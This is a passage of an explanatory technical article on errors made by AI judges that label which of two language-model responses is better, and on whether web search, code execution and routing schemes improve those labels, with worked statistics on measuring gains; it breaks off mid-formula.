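# Using external checks to improve AI-generated preference labels

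## Preference labels written by AI judges, and the errors in them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect many of these labels to compare and train models. People can write the labels, but this is slow and expensive, so language models now do much of the labelling. A model used this way may be called an AI annotator, an LLM-as-a-judge, or simply a judge.

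A web search or a short program could catch some of the mistakes that AI judges make. Since 2023, researchers have been connecting judges to such tools, with mixed results.

### Pairs, labels and judges

Two responses to the same prompt form a pair. Suppose a user asks when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened and how old it was in 2025. Response A reads: "It opened in 1890, so it was 135 years old." Response B reads: "The Forth Bridge, a true masterpiece of Victorian engineering, opened to great celebration in 1882, which made it a remarkable 143 years old!" Construction began in 1882, but the bridge opened in 1890. The arithmetic in Response B is correct but uses the wrong date, so the right label is "A is better".

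To get a label from a judge, a developer puts the prompt, both responses and an instruction into one text. The instruction can be very short. The simplest judge tested in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) is told only to select the better text. Another, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, first writes its own answer to the prompt. Software has to read the verdict, so many developers require a fixed format, such as a short justification followed by a field that holds "A", "B" or, in some designs, "tie".

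A judge can also score each response separately, and the higher score decides the label. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. Separate scoring scales better, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but it can miss small differences between two responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two methods agreed in at least 95% of the cases where neither produced a tie.

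Testers compare a judge's labels with ground-truth labels, which they take as correct. They may know the correct label from how they built the pair, for example by inserting a false date into one response, or they may ask experts. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's label matches the ground-truth label, and random guessing gives an agreement of about 50%.

### How developers use the labels

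The most visible use of these labels is to rank models by their share of wins, where each label counts as a win for the model whose response the judge preferred. Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the pairs where neither called a tie.

Labels also train reward models, which are models that score responses. For a prompt x, a preferred response y and a rejected response z, the usual training loss, which Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, set out, is

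−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z))

where r is the score and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response already has the higher score. Say the reward model gives Response A a score of 2 and Response B a score of 1. With the correct label the loss is about 0.31. With the wrong label it is about 1.31, and training reduces it by raising the score of the response with the false date. A chat model that then trains against this reward model gets credit for similar answers.

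Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the chat model directly, without a reward model. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. Neither the DPO loss nor the reward model's loss includes a term for whether the label is correct.

### Five kinds of error

The wrong label for the bridge pair, "B is better", could have several causes, and evidence from outside the judge would help with only some of them.

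| Kind of error | How it could arise in the bridge pair | Can an outside check correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or false knowledge | The judge has 1882 in memory as the opening year | Yes, if a reliable source is within reach |
| Miscalculation, or guessing what a program does | The judge works out 2025 − 1890 as 125 and rejects A | Yes, by doing the sum or running the program |
| Reliance on surface cues | B is longer and sounds surer | Only if the responses also differ in something testable |
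| Wrong criterion | The judge rewards vivid writing, although the label should record accuracy | No; the instructions have to change |
| Disagreement among informed people | If B had the right date, some readers would still want the short answer and others the colourful one | No; no fact settles it |

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on how missing knowledge affects AI judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts graded responses from six models, and the researchers paired correct responses with incorrect ones. They measured the AI judges' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it could answer itself and 0.30 on questions it could not. Phi-4,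 a smaller model, scored −0.08 on the questions it could not answer, which is about chance. When the prompt included an expert's answer, GPT-4o rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so it could compare the responses once it had the information it lacked. A search tool can also supply that information, but has to find it first.

Weak arithmetic causes some calculation errors, but a judge can also make them on problems it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials. It could solve an elementary problem of this sort when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Twenty trials with a 2023 model are weak evidence of the error rate today.

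AI judges can do worse than chance when comparing code. Findeis and colleagues paired working solutions to 310 competition problems with failing solutions by GPT-4. Judges built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, without tools, chose the working program only 26% to 42% of the time. If they had simply been unable to follow the code, they would have scored about 50%. The researchers suspect that the judges favoured the style of a GPT model, in which case they relied on style instead of working out whether the code was correct.

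Surface cues are features of an answer that the judge wasn't asked to consider. Order and length were the first that researchers studied closely. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers in both orders, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. They also padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in the answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

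*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 in this way, using pairs that should be judged a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts in favour of a feature minus the share against it, so 0 means no bias. Formatting had the largest effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 in favour of markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content; Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o 0.10. Scores for length ranged from 0.44 in favour of the longer response for Llama 3.3 to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, a slight preference for the shorter one.

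A separate test measured bias towards the response shown first. All five models scored at most 0.04, and Soumik concludes that this bias is now negligible. That conclusion seems too strong, because the test used two identical responses, and even the judges of 2023 rated identical responses as a tie. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine judges always chose the first response in pairwise tasks.

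*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident wording, even when the content is wrong, among the known faults of AI judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes an "authority bias" towards answers with citations, including fabricated ones. Findeis and colleagues point to evidence that assertive wording also sways people's judgments of what is true.

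Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is harder to isolate because a model's own answers may actually be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes it as a particular concern for the validity of evaluation. Krumdick and colleagues could separate self-preference from answer quality because experts had already graded every response. On average, judges passed incorrect responses more often when they had written them themselves. Including an expert's answer in the prompt reduced this difference.

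An outside check can outweigh a cue, though it cannot remove it. A search result that gives the date as 1890 is a reason to reject Response B, however well it reads. If both responses had the right date, there would be nothing left to test, and the judging procedure would have to change instead, for example by judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differ.

A judge applies a wrong criterion when it weighs a real quality that should not affect the label. Findeis and colleagues found this error in safety pairs, where one response refuses a dangerous request and the label should favour the refusal. Their tool-using judge sometimes fact-checked the responses and chose the more accurate one. Fact-checking did not help because the label should not have depended on accuracy. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a related fault called "fallacy oversight", in which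 a judge considers only the final result and ignores errors in the reasoning that led to it.

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, two human experts chose the same response on 81% of first-turn pairs when ties were excluded, and on 63% when ties were included. Experts also disagree about whether a response is correct. Krumdick and colleagues collected three expert opinions on each response, and for 14% of the responses the experts either reached no consensus or agreed only that they were not sure. The researchers excluded those responses, and Findeis and colleagues likewise tested mainly on pairs where experts agree. Published agreement scores therefore describe pairs that have a right answer, but ordinary chat prompts will produce many pairs without one.

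### External checks and reference answers

An external check tests a response using something outside the judge, such as search results or the output of a program. Querying the same model again or telling it to think for longer can improve a label, but neither is an external check. Checks also make errors. A check gives a false pass when it accepts a wrong response and a false fail when it rejects a right one.

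Checking a response is different from comparing it with a reference answer, which is an answer someone has already established as correct. If the judge has a reference for the bridge question ("1890; 135 years"), it only has to see which response matches. This is much easier, and Krumdick and colleagues found that a small model with an expert's answer could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

The reference answer has to be right, though. Of GPT-4's 40 reference answers to the MT-Bench questions in the study, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 when they were given an expert's reference, 0.46 when given none, and 0.21 when given a deliberately wrong one.

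Some developers use the judge's own answer as the reference, with mixed results. In the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, this reduced GPT-4's failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. On the questions that GPT-4o could not answer, it lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. A self-written reference probably makes a judge less likely to be misled by mistakes in the answers it grades, but more likely to stick to its own mistakes.

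Most prompts that need labels are new and have no reference answer, so an external check has to produce its evidence at the time of labelling. A judge without tools has only the text it is given and what it learned in training. *VerifyBench* (2025), for instance, includes a reference-free prompt that gives the model a mathematics problem and a solution, with instructions to analyse them and answer yes or no.

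### Why search results are only partly external

For the bridge pair, a search would probably return pages that mention both 1882 and 1890. Only the pages come from outside, because the judge or another language model writes the query, reads the pages, and decides which year refers to the opening and how much that matters. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their own fact-checking tool relies on the language model to assess what the search returns. Arithmetic depends less on the model, since an interpreter computes 2025 − 1890 the same way regardless of the judge's answer, but a model still writes the program and reads the output.

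Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how much AI judges' memory interferes with grading by a supplied reference. They replaced the correct reference answers in four question sets with false ones and asked thirteen judges to grade by the reference in the prompt. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a randomly chosen answer of the same type. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets. Accuracy barely fell when the false reference matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that the errors came from memory and not from confusion about the task.

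The experiment used reference answers, but a judge that reads a web page must also choose between the text and its memory. It is uncertain whether newer models still favor memory over the text. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that GPT-5.2 may be more prone to this, but the warning is extrapolated from how the model answers questions when text and memory conflict, whereas Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a grader. Judges are sometimes right to resist the text, because web pages, like references, can be wrong. The experiment's replacement references were false, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges grade correctly because they overruled a wrong reference. Whether or not the judge is right to resist, its label still depends partly on the beliefs that the search was meant to test.

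### A short history

AI feedback entered the training of chat models in 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published constitutional AI, which replaces human preference labels for harmlessness with a model's. In October 2023 Li and colleagues presented Themis, a reward model trained to call seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter and a search engine. On their test set it ranked 93.3% of pairs correctly, against 75.6% for the same base model without tools, but it did worse than that model on the web-search questions (64.9% against 72.4%). Findeis and colleagues later could not get Themis to perform above chance on their datasets, but said their set-up might be at fault. Their own system, from July 2025, needed no training. It prompted existing models such as GPT-4o to use search and code execution, and passed pairs that suited no tool to an ordinary judge. From late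 2025 researchers turned to training judges to decide when to call a tool.

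## Measuring a judge's errors before adding a tool

A tool is only useful if the judge makes errors that the tool could correct. Developers therefore need to know how often the judge is wrong on their own pairs, and why. The work has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of pairs from the prompts and responses that the judge will label in practice.
2. Get a ground-truth label for each pair.
3. Run the judge on every pair in both response orders.
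4. Sort the wrong labels into the five kinds of error described above.
5. Try a better prompt and measure again before building any tool.

### Sampling and labelling the pairs

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a sample of the real workload. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that the judges' ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that scores on established benchmarks only weakly predicted how well judges match people's preferences in interactive coding.

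A random sample may contain very few pairs of the type a tool is meant for. If 5% of prompts ask for code, a sample of 200 pairs will include about ten. The developer can draw extra code pairs and report the results on them separately. The random sample can then be used to estimate how much a gain on code would matter overall.

Good labels take several people. To build *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark on following instructions, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently judge each response wherever a script could not, while a third person made spot checks and settled disagreements. Two annotators then reviewed every resulting preference, and the researchers kept only the 71.2% that both accepted. Developers who filter their pairs this way should record how many they drop, because the judge will still have to label pairs like the ones they dropped.

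### Three test sets and their flaws

Findeis and colleagues built three test sets for their experiments with tools, and each one affects the scores in its own way.

The researchers built LongFact pairwise from 100 prompts in LongFact, an existing collection of prompts that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o mini wrote two responses to each prompt. The researchers inserted one to three errors by hand into one response, such as a wrong name, number or date, and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. In their published example, the preferred response gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa eight storeys and the other gives it nine.

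One model wrote both responses, so the judge can learn very little from style and has to find a wrong detail among many correct ones. However, the preferred response can still contain errors that the researchers missed. In the Pisa example, it dates the last bell to 1377, although the tower's largest bell dates from the 1650s. A judge that checked the facts thoroughly would count that against the preferred response, and might then choose the other one and lose a point.

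Three non-expert annotators also labelled this set. On average, they marked 18% of pairs as ties and agreed with the ground truth on 76.83% of the rest. The AI judges had to choose a response every time. Counting each of the annotators' ties as half correct, the expected result of a guess, lowers their agreement to about 72%.

Judges without tools did worse than chance on the 310 pairs of programs in APPS competition pairwise. The working program is always by a human and the failing one by GPT-4, so a judge that favored the style of contest programmers would score well without following the code. Running the programs raised agreement to just over 70%, but the judges' low starting point probably exaggerates the value of a tool. Part of the gain may come from overriding a preference for GPT's style, and that preference would matter less when one model writes both responses.

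GSM8k hard pairwise contains 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o failed to solve, each with the reference solution and GPT-4o's wrong answer. The set is unusually hard for a judge built on GPT-4o, because it has to reject GPT-4o's own answers. This makes the set unfair for comparing GPT-4o with judges built on other models.

Selecting problems that a strong model failed also tends to pick out problems with faulty labels, because a model that answers correctly appears to have failed if the reference solution is wrong. Findeis and colleagues found two such problems, about 2% of the set, by consulting public error reports and solving the remaining problems themselves.

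The answers to some of the other problems depend on how the reader understands the question. In the published example, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and brings in $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. GPT-4o and the reference solution both correctly divide 90 by 7.5 to get 12, but GPT-4o gives 12 as its answer, while the reference solution gives 13, the first year with a profit. A calculator would confirm the arithmetic in both.

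### Running the judge and sorting its errors

Testers can average a judge's results across the two response orders, since testing in only one order can be badly misleading. RewardBench, a widely used collection of 2,981 pairs, lists the correct response first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first response would get a perfect score unless the tester shuffled the order.

Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge was from choosing the first response half the time. On MT-Bench, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, it was 8.3 points. These results are hard to reconcile with Soumik's conclusion that order bias is now negligible.

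Outputs that software cannot read should count as errors, as they do in *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026). Leaving them out would overstate the accuracy of a judge that breaks the required format on difficult pairs. This matters especially when comparing with a tool-using judge, because Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o often did not follow the format once it had access to tools.

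The cause of a wrong label is rarely obvious from the label alone, but a few extra tests can narrow it down:

- Ask the judge the original question without showing it the responses. A wrong answer points to missing knowledge or a miscalculation.
- Rewrite both responses in the same format and at a similar length. If the label changes, the judge was probably relying on a surface cue.
- Read the judge's justification. It may mention a quality that should not affect the label, although judges do not always give the real reason for a verdict.
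- Show the pair to another expert. If the experts disagree, the pair may not have a right answer.

The results show the most that tools could improve the judge. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 pairs: 9 because it lacks a fact, 3 because it miscalculates, and 8 because it applies the wrong criterion. A perfect fact-checker would raise agreement from 80% to 89%, and a perfect calculator would add another 3 points. Fixing the other 8 errors would require better instructions.

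### Trying a better prompt

Changing the prompt takes less work than adding a tool and can make as much difference. On LongFact pairwise, GPT-4o agreed with the ground truth on 63% of pairs when the prompt simply asked for the better text. It agreed on 78% with the more detailed Arena-Hard prompt and a different method of reading the verdict, with nothing else changed.

A weak prompt can also make a tool look better than it is. With fact-checking added, the two judges scored 81% and 80%, so the tool appeared to add 18 points to one and 2 to the other. Findeis and colleagues recommend testing simpler configurations carefully before adopting tools.

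Other changes can improve a judge without adding a tool. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions with verifiable answers. It scored 61.9% when it graded each response separately and 74.8% when it compared the two responses directly. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found that letting GPT-5.6 reason before its verdict raised its JudgeBench score from 84.4% to 93.1%.

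More detailed instructions do not always make a judge more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave judges a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. GPT-5.2's accuracy in judging the structure of scientific surveys rose from 42% to 72%, but its accuracy in judging their content fell from 33% to 20%. Developers should therefore choose a prompt on one set of pairs and measure its accuracy on another. If they try several prompts on the same pairs and report the best score, some of the improvement will be due to luck.

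### Saturated benchmarks and those with room left

A benchmark is saturated when judges already score so high that it can hardly show an improvement. RewardBench includes several sets of 164 pairs based on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems. A simple GPT-4o judge scored above 97% on all of them, so in each set a tool could correct at most five labels and could make about 160 correct ones wrong.

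The strongest models now make few errors on JudgeBench. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 66.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%. Cheaper judges still make many errors on the same pairs. Benchmarks on code, exact instructions and long documents leave more room for improvement, at least for the judges tested on them.

| Benchmark | What the judge does | Scores without tools | Tested by | Room to show a gain |
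|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Finds the correct response in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | Claude Opus 5.5: 94.7%; Claude Haiku 5.5: 70.1% | Subramanian | Little for the strongest judges, plenty for cheaper ones |
| RewardBench 2 | Picks the best of four responses (guessing gives 25%) | Claude Opus 5.5: 88.5%; GPT-5.6 with reasoning: 87.8% | Subramanian | Some |
| CodeJudgeBench | Compares programs, repairs and tests | RRM-32B: 76.3%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 66.5% | Xu and colleagues | Plenty for judges of 2025 |
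| IF-RewardBench | Ranks responses by how well they follow instructions | Gemini 3 Pro: rank correlation of 0.609; humans: 0.755 | Wen and colleagues | Plenty |
| LongJudgeBench | Judges documents that average over 9,000 tokens | GLM-5.1: 61%; GPT-5.2: 46% | Chen and colleagues | Plenty, but partly on matters of taste |

A low score does not always mean a tool could help. All 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues scored between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench, where human experts often disagree. LongJudgeBench includes creative writing, and a search can't determine which piece is better. A tool is more likely to help with the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, which uses constraints that a program can verify. Claude Opus 4 scored only 41.9% on that part in 2025, compared with 76.5% on the whole benchmark.

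### Margins of error and the paired test

An agreement score is an estimate based on a sample of pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a score p on n independent questions as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. For 80% agreement on 100 pairs, the standard error is 4 points and the margin about 8, so the true figure plausibly lies anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

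Small samples can produce odd rankings. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 75% for GPT-6 on RewardBench 2, while Subramanian reports 82.7% for the older GPT-5.6 run without reasoning. The GPT-6 score comes from 100 prompts and has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so it isn't good evidence that the newer model is worse.

If two judges label different sets of 100 pairs and both score around 80%, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 11 points. Giving both judges the same pairs usually makes the comparison more precise, because they tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. The tester then counts the pairs that only the tool-using judge got right and the pairs that only the original judge got right. Pairs that both judges got right or both got wrong do not affect the result.

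If the tool made no difference overall, each changed pair would be as likely to be fixed as broken. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Researchers usually treat a difference as real when the p-value is below 5%. The splits below are illustrative and assume a judge that starts at 65% accuracy on 100 pairs.

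| Fixed | Broken | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 points | 75% |
| 24 | 6 | 18 points | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 points | 0.2% |
| 30 | 20 | 10 points | 20% |

The 6–4 split doesn't show a gain, while the 24–6 split is strong evidence of one. The last two rows have the same net gain, but only one is convincing, so reports should give both counts as well as the score difference. The broken pairs are also worth reading one by one because they show where the tool does harm.

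The same test shows why a saturated benchmark is of little use. On a HumanEval set with five wrong labels, a tool that fixed all five and broke none would have a p-value of 6%, which is still above the usual threshold. On LongFact, the 2-point gain over the Arena-Hard prompt is too small to establish an improvement, because even fixing two pairs and breaking none would give a p-value of 50%. The 15-point gain from changing the prompt is more secure because it exceeds the margin of about 12.5 points that would apply if the two judges had labelled different pairs.

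Developers can use the same reasoning to decide how many pairs to label. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls a 7-point difference in win rates a small effect for a test with only a few hundred items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 80% to 87%, a developer would need about 440 pairs for each judge if the judges labelled different pairs, but usually fewer if they labelled the same pairs and the developer used a paired test.

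Testing many tools or prompts also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. If a tester runs independent tests on ten changes that have no effect, with a 5% significance threshold for each, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes corrections that make the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

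### Why repeated runs do not replace more pairs

Researchers often run a judge several times with different random seeds, because its verdict on a pair can change from run to run. Findeis and colleagues used five seeds for most results and drew error bars from the standard deviation across seeds. Those bars show how much the judge varies on the same pairs, but not how much the score might change with a different sample of pairs.

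Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. If every pair has its own probability of a correct label, the variance of the average score over n pairs is

(variance between pairs + average variance within a pair) / n

Running the judge K times divides only the second term by K. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

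Many judges vary less than that, so repeating the test helps even less. A judge that is always right on 80 pairs and always wrong on the other 20 will score 80% on every run. The error bar across seeds will be zero, but the margin of error from testing only 100 pairs is still about 8 points. A judge's verdicts can also be both consistent and biased. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, the two judges with the strongest order bias, gave almost the same verdicts on every repeat of the test.

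Treating five runs on 100 pairs as 500 independent observations would wrongly shrink the reported margin to 3.5 points. A tester can make the same mistake by counting the two orders of a pair as two pairs, or by treating several pairs with the same prompt as independent. Miller recommends grouping related items when calculating the standard error, and found that grouping made the standard error up to three times as large on existing benchmarks. A single run on 500 unrelated pairs would reduce the margin to 3.5 points, but the developer would have to pay for 400 more ground-truth labels.

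## Deciding which pairs to check and how much the result counts

Once developers know which errors a judge makes, they can choose external checks that might correct them. Running every check on every pair would be slow, and an irrelevant result can turn a correct label into a wrong one. A labelling system therefore needs a router, the step that selects which checks, if any, to run on each pair. It also needs a way to turn the results into a label, because the checks and the judge will sometimes disagree.

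### The Evaluation Agent, step by step

The system that Findeis and colleagues built, the Evaluation Agent, has three tools: a fact-checker that searches the web, a code interpreter, and a maths checker that uses the same interpreter with different instructions. It labels a pair as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one response and answers a fixed set of questions about the response. It then does the same for the other response.
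2. The software uses the answers to choose tools for each response.
3. Each chosen tool runs once on the response.
4. In a final call, a model reads the prompt, both responses and all the tool results, writes a short justification and selects one response.
5. If no tool suits either response, the system skips steps 3 and 4 and uses the label of a fallback judge, which is an ordinary judge without tools.

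Use of the code interpreter depends on one yes-or-no question, whether the text might benefit from running code. The maths checker also has one, whether the text involves maths or arithmetic that may need careful checking. For the fact-checker, the model answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the response contains facts that a search could check, could come from a wiki page, solves a maths problem, and gives a word count. It also rates from 0 to 5 how confident it is that a search would help. The questions about maths and word counts are included because a search can't help with either.

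For the Forth Bridge pair, the router would probably choose both the fact-checker and the maths checker. The fact-checker should reject Response B's date, but the maths checker may well pass its sum. The model in the final call then has to work out that correct arithmetic doesn't make up for a wrong date. Its prompt includes an instruction to take the tool results into account, but no rule for how much they should count.

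Because the router assesses each response separately, a tool may suit only one of them. For example, one response might give dates and statistics while the other asks the user to clarify the question. The system then chooses at random, with equal probability, between using the fallback judge and continuing with the tools. The expected accuracy is the average of the two options, so if the fallback judge were right on 70% of such pairs and the tools on 60%, it would be 65%. Developers with enough labelled pairs of this kind could find out which option is more accurate and always use it. That would also stop the same pair from getting different labels on different runs.

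On the three test sets built for the tools, the router almost always ran a tool, using the fallback judge on only 0.2% of the code pairs, 0.3% of the maths pairs and 2.2% of the factual pairs. These figures don't measure whether it chose the right tool. The researchers also tried 1,554 chat and safety pairs from RewardBench, most of which the tools were not designed for. The router ran tools on 26.1% of them and used the fallback judge on the rest. Agreement fell by about 2 points at worst. The researchers inspected 30 failures and found that the system had chosen the wrong tool in 9 of them. They advise letting a tool run only on a narrow range of tasks where developers are confident that it helps.

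### The same tools without a scaffold

A scaffold is the set of fixed prompts and steps that determine when and how a model uses its tools. To see whether the scaffold mattered, Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search but let it decide when to use them. They tested two ordinary judge prompts on the three target sets and the chat and safety pairs.

Access to the tools did not notably improve scores on any of the four sets, and some scores fell. The increase in unreadable answers mentioned earlier occurred with the Arena-Hard prompt, especially on the factual pairs and the chat and safety pairs. The researchers had seen something similar during development, when early versions that gave the model more freedom to plan its own checks were too unreliable to be useful.

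The experiment does not show which part of the scaffold helped. The Evaluation Agent makes the model fill in fixed fields at every step, whereas the Arena-Hard judge writes free text that the software has to search for a verdict. Some of the difference may come from the output format and not from the routing or the separate tool steps. The researchers also did not adjust the prompts for tool use, though doing so might have reduced the number of unreadable answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may need less guidance.

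### Routing from the prompt alone

A router can also choose which checks to run before it reads any response. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes RewardAgent, which combines a reward model with two checking agents, which are language models following fixed steps. One agent checks factual claims, and the other writes small programs to check requirements such as length, keywords and format. RewardAgent's router reads the user's prompt and a short description of each check, then lists the checks needed.

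Both responses get the same checks under this design, so there is no need for a coin toss. One routing decision also covers any number of responses to the same prompt. But the router has to predict what the responses will contain. If a user asks for a bedtime story about the Forth Bridge, one response may include the bridge's opening date even though the user didn't ask for any facts.

Peng and colleagues chose the checks by hand to measure how much the router's mistakes hurt performance. They used the factual check for all pairs from JudgeBench's knowledge questions and RM-Bench's chat questions, and the requirements check for all pairs in IFBench, their own set of 444 pairs. They built one version of the system on GPT-4o mini and another on Llama 3 8B, and used a small coding model to write the Llama version's programs.

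| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini, router | GPT-4o mini, by hand | Llama 3 8B, router | Llama 3 8B, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 68.2% | 70.1% | 52.9% | 73.1% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 73.1% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| IFBench | 75.5% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 68.5% |

Llama 3 8B was a poor router. On JudgeBench, the system got 52.9% with it, below the 55.5% the researchers got by replacing both checks with a simple score from the same model. Choosing the check by hand added 20.2 points, so the factual check was useful on its own. With GPT-4o mini, the gain on JudgeBench was only 1.9 points, which is fewer than seven of the benchmark's 350 labels and could be due to chance.

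These results are more informative about routing than about external evidence. In the versions shown here, the factual check took its evidence from the language model's own memory, and switching to web search slightly lowered the overall scores. The researchers also chose one check for each benchmark, not for each pair, so a very good router could do even better. Choosing by hand is practical only when developers know in advance what kind of pairs they have, for example when code questions arrive separately from general chat.

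### How many misrouted pairs a tool can afford

A tool that improves accuracy on suitable pairs can still lower overall accuracy if the router sends it too many unsuitable ones. Suppose that 20% of pairs are suitable and that the tool raises accuracy on them by 15 points, which adds 3 points overall. Suppose also that the tool lowers accuracy by 30 points on the unsuitable pairs it checks. If the router sends it a share m of the unsuitable pairs, the overall loss is 0.8 × m × 30, or 24m points. The gain exceeds this loss only if the router misroutes fewer than 12.5% of the unsuitable pairs.

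In general, the limit is

m < s·g / ((1 − s)·l)

where s is the share of suitable pairs, g the gain on each suitable pair and l the loss on each misrouted one, both in percentage points. The limit is much stricter for rare tasks. With the same gain and loss, a tool that suits only 5% of pairs can afford to have 2.6% of the others misrouted. The router may also overlook suitable pairs. If it found only 80% of them in the original example, the gain would fall to 2.4 points and the limit to 10%.

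The Evaluation Agent's router ran tools on 26.1% of the chat and safety pairs, about twice the limit in the example. However, agreement fell by only about 2 points at worst across the whole set, or about 8 points on the pairs where tools ran. With an 8-point loss, the limit in the example rises from 12.5% to 47%. A router can therefore run tools on many pairs that don't need them if the final step usually ignores irrelevant results. The loss may still be much larger than 8 points on particular kinds of pair, so developers should measure l separately for each kind.

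### Adding the results to a reward score

RewardAgent combines its results with a formula. For a prompt x and a response y, the total score is

r(x, y) = λ·r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i·a_i(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, a_i is the score from check i, and λ and w_i are weights. The sum covers only the checks that the router chose. The response with the higher total wins.

Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1, but this does not give the parts equal influence, because each part's influence depends on how far its scores for the two responses can differ. The table uses made-up scores for the bridge pair, with a reward model that wrongly prefers Response B.

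| Reward model (A, B) | Factual check (A, B) | Total (A, B) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1, 0 | 3, 4 | B |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1.2, 0.4 | A |
| 2, 4 | 9, 2 | 11, 6 | A |

RewardAgent's requirements check gives each response a score from 0 to 1, the average of several results that are each 0 or 1. When this score is added to the reward model's score with equal weight, it can change the difference between two responses by at most 1. A response that scores 1 on the check is therefore certain to be preferred to one that scores 0 only if the reward model's scores for two responses always differ by less than 1.

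The scale of the factual check is less clear. The paper's main text describes a score from 0 to 1, but the published prompt uses a scale of 1 to 10 for each response. If the system adds those scores without rescaling them, the factual difference between two responses can reach 9, and a difference of just one point would cancel out the difference between meeting every requirement and meeting none. Peng and colleagues also do not give the range of ArmoRM, the reward model they used, so it is hard to know how often the checks could outweigh its score. They suggest that later systems could adjust the weights to suit each prompt.

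One way to choose weights is to put everything on the scale of the reward model's training loss. For a reward model trained with the loss given earlier, σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)) is the estimated probability that response y is better than response z. A difference of 2 means about 88%. A check that is right p of the time, and whose errors are independent of the reward model's, should add

ln(p / (1 − p))

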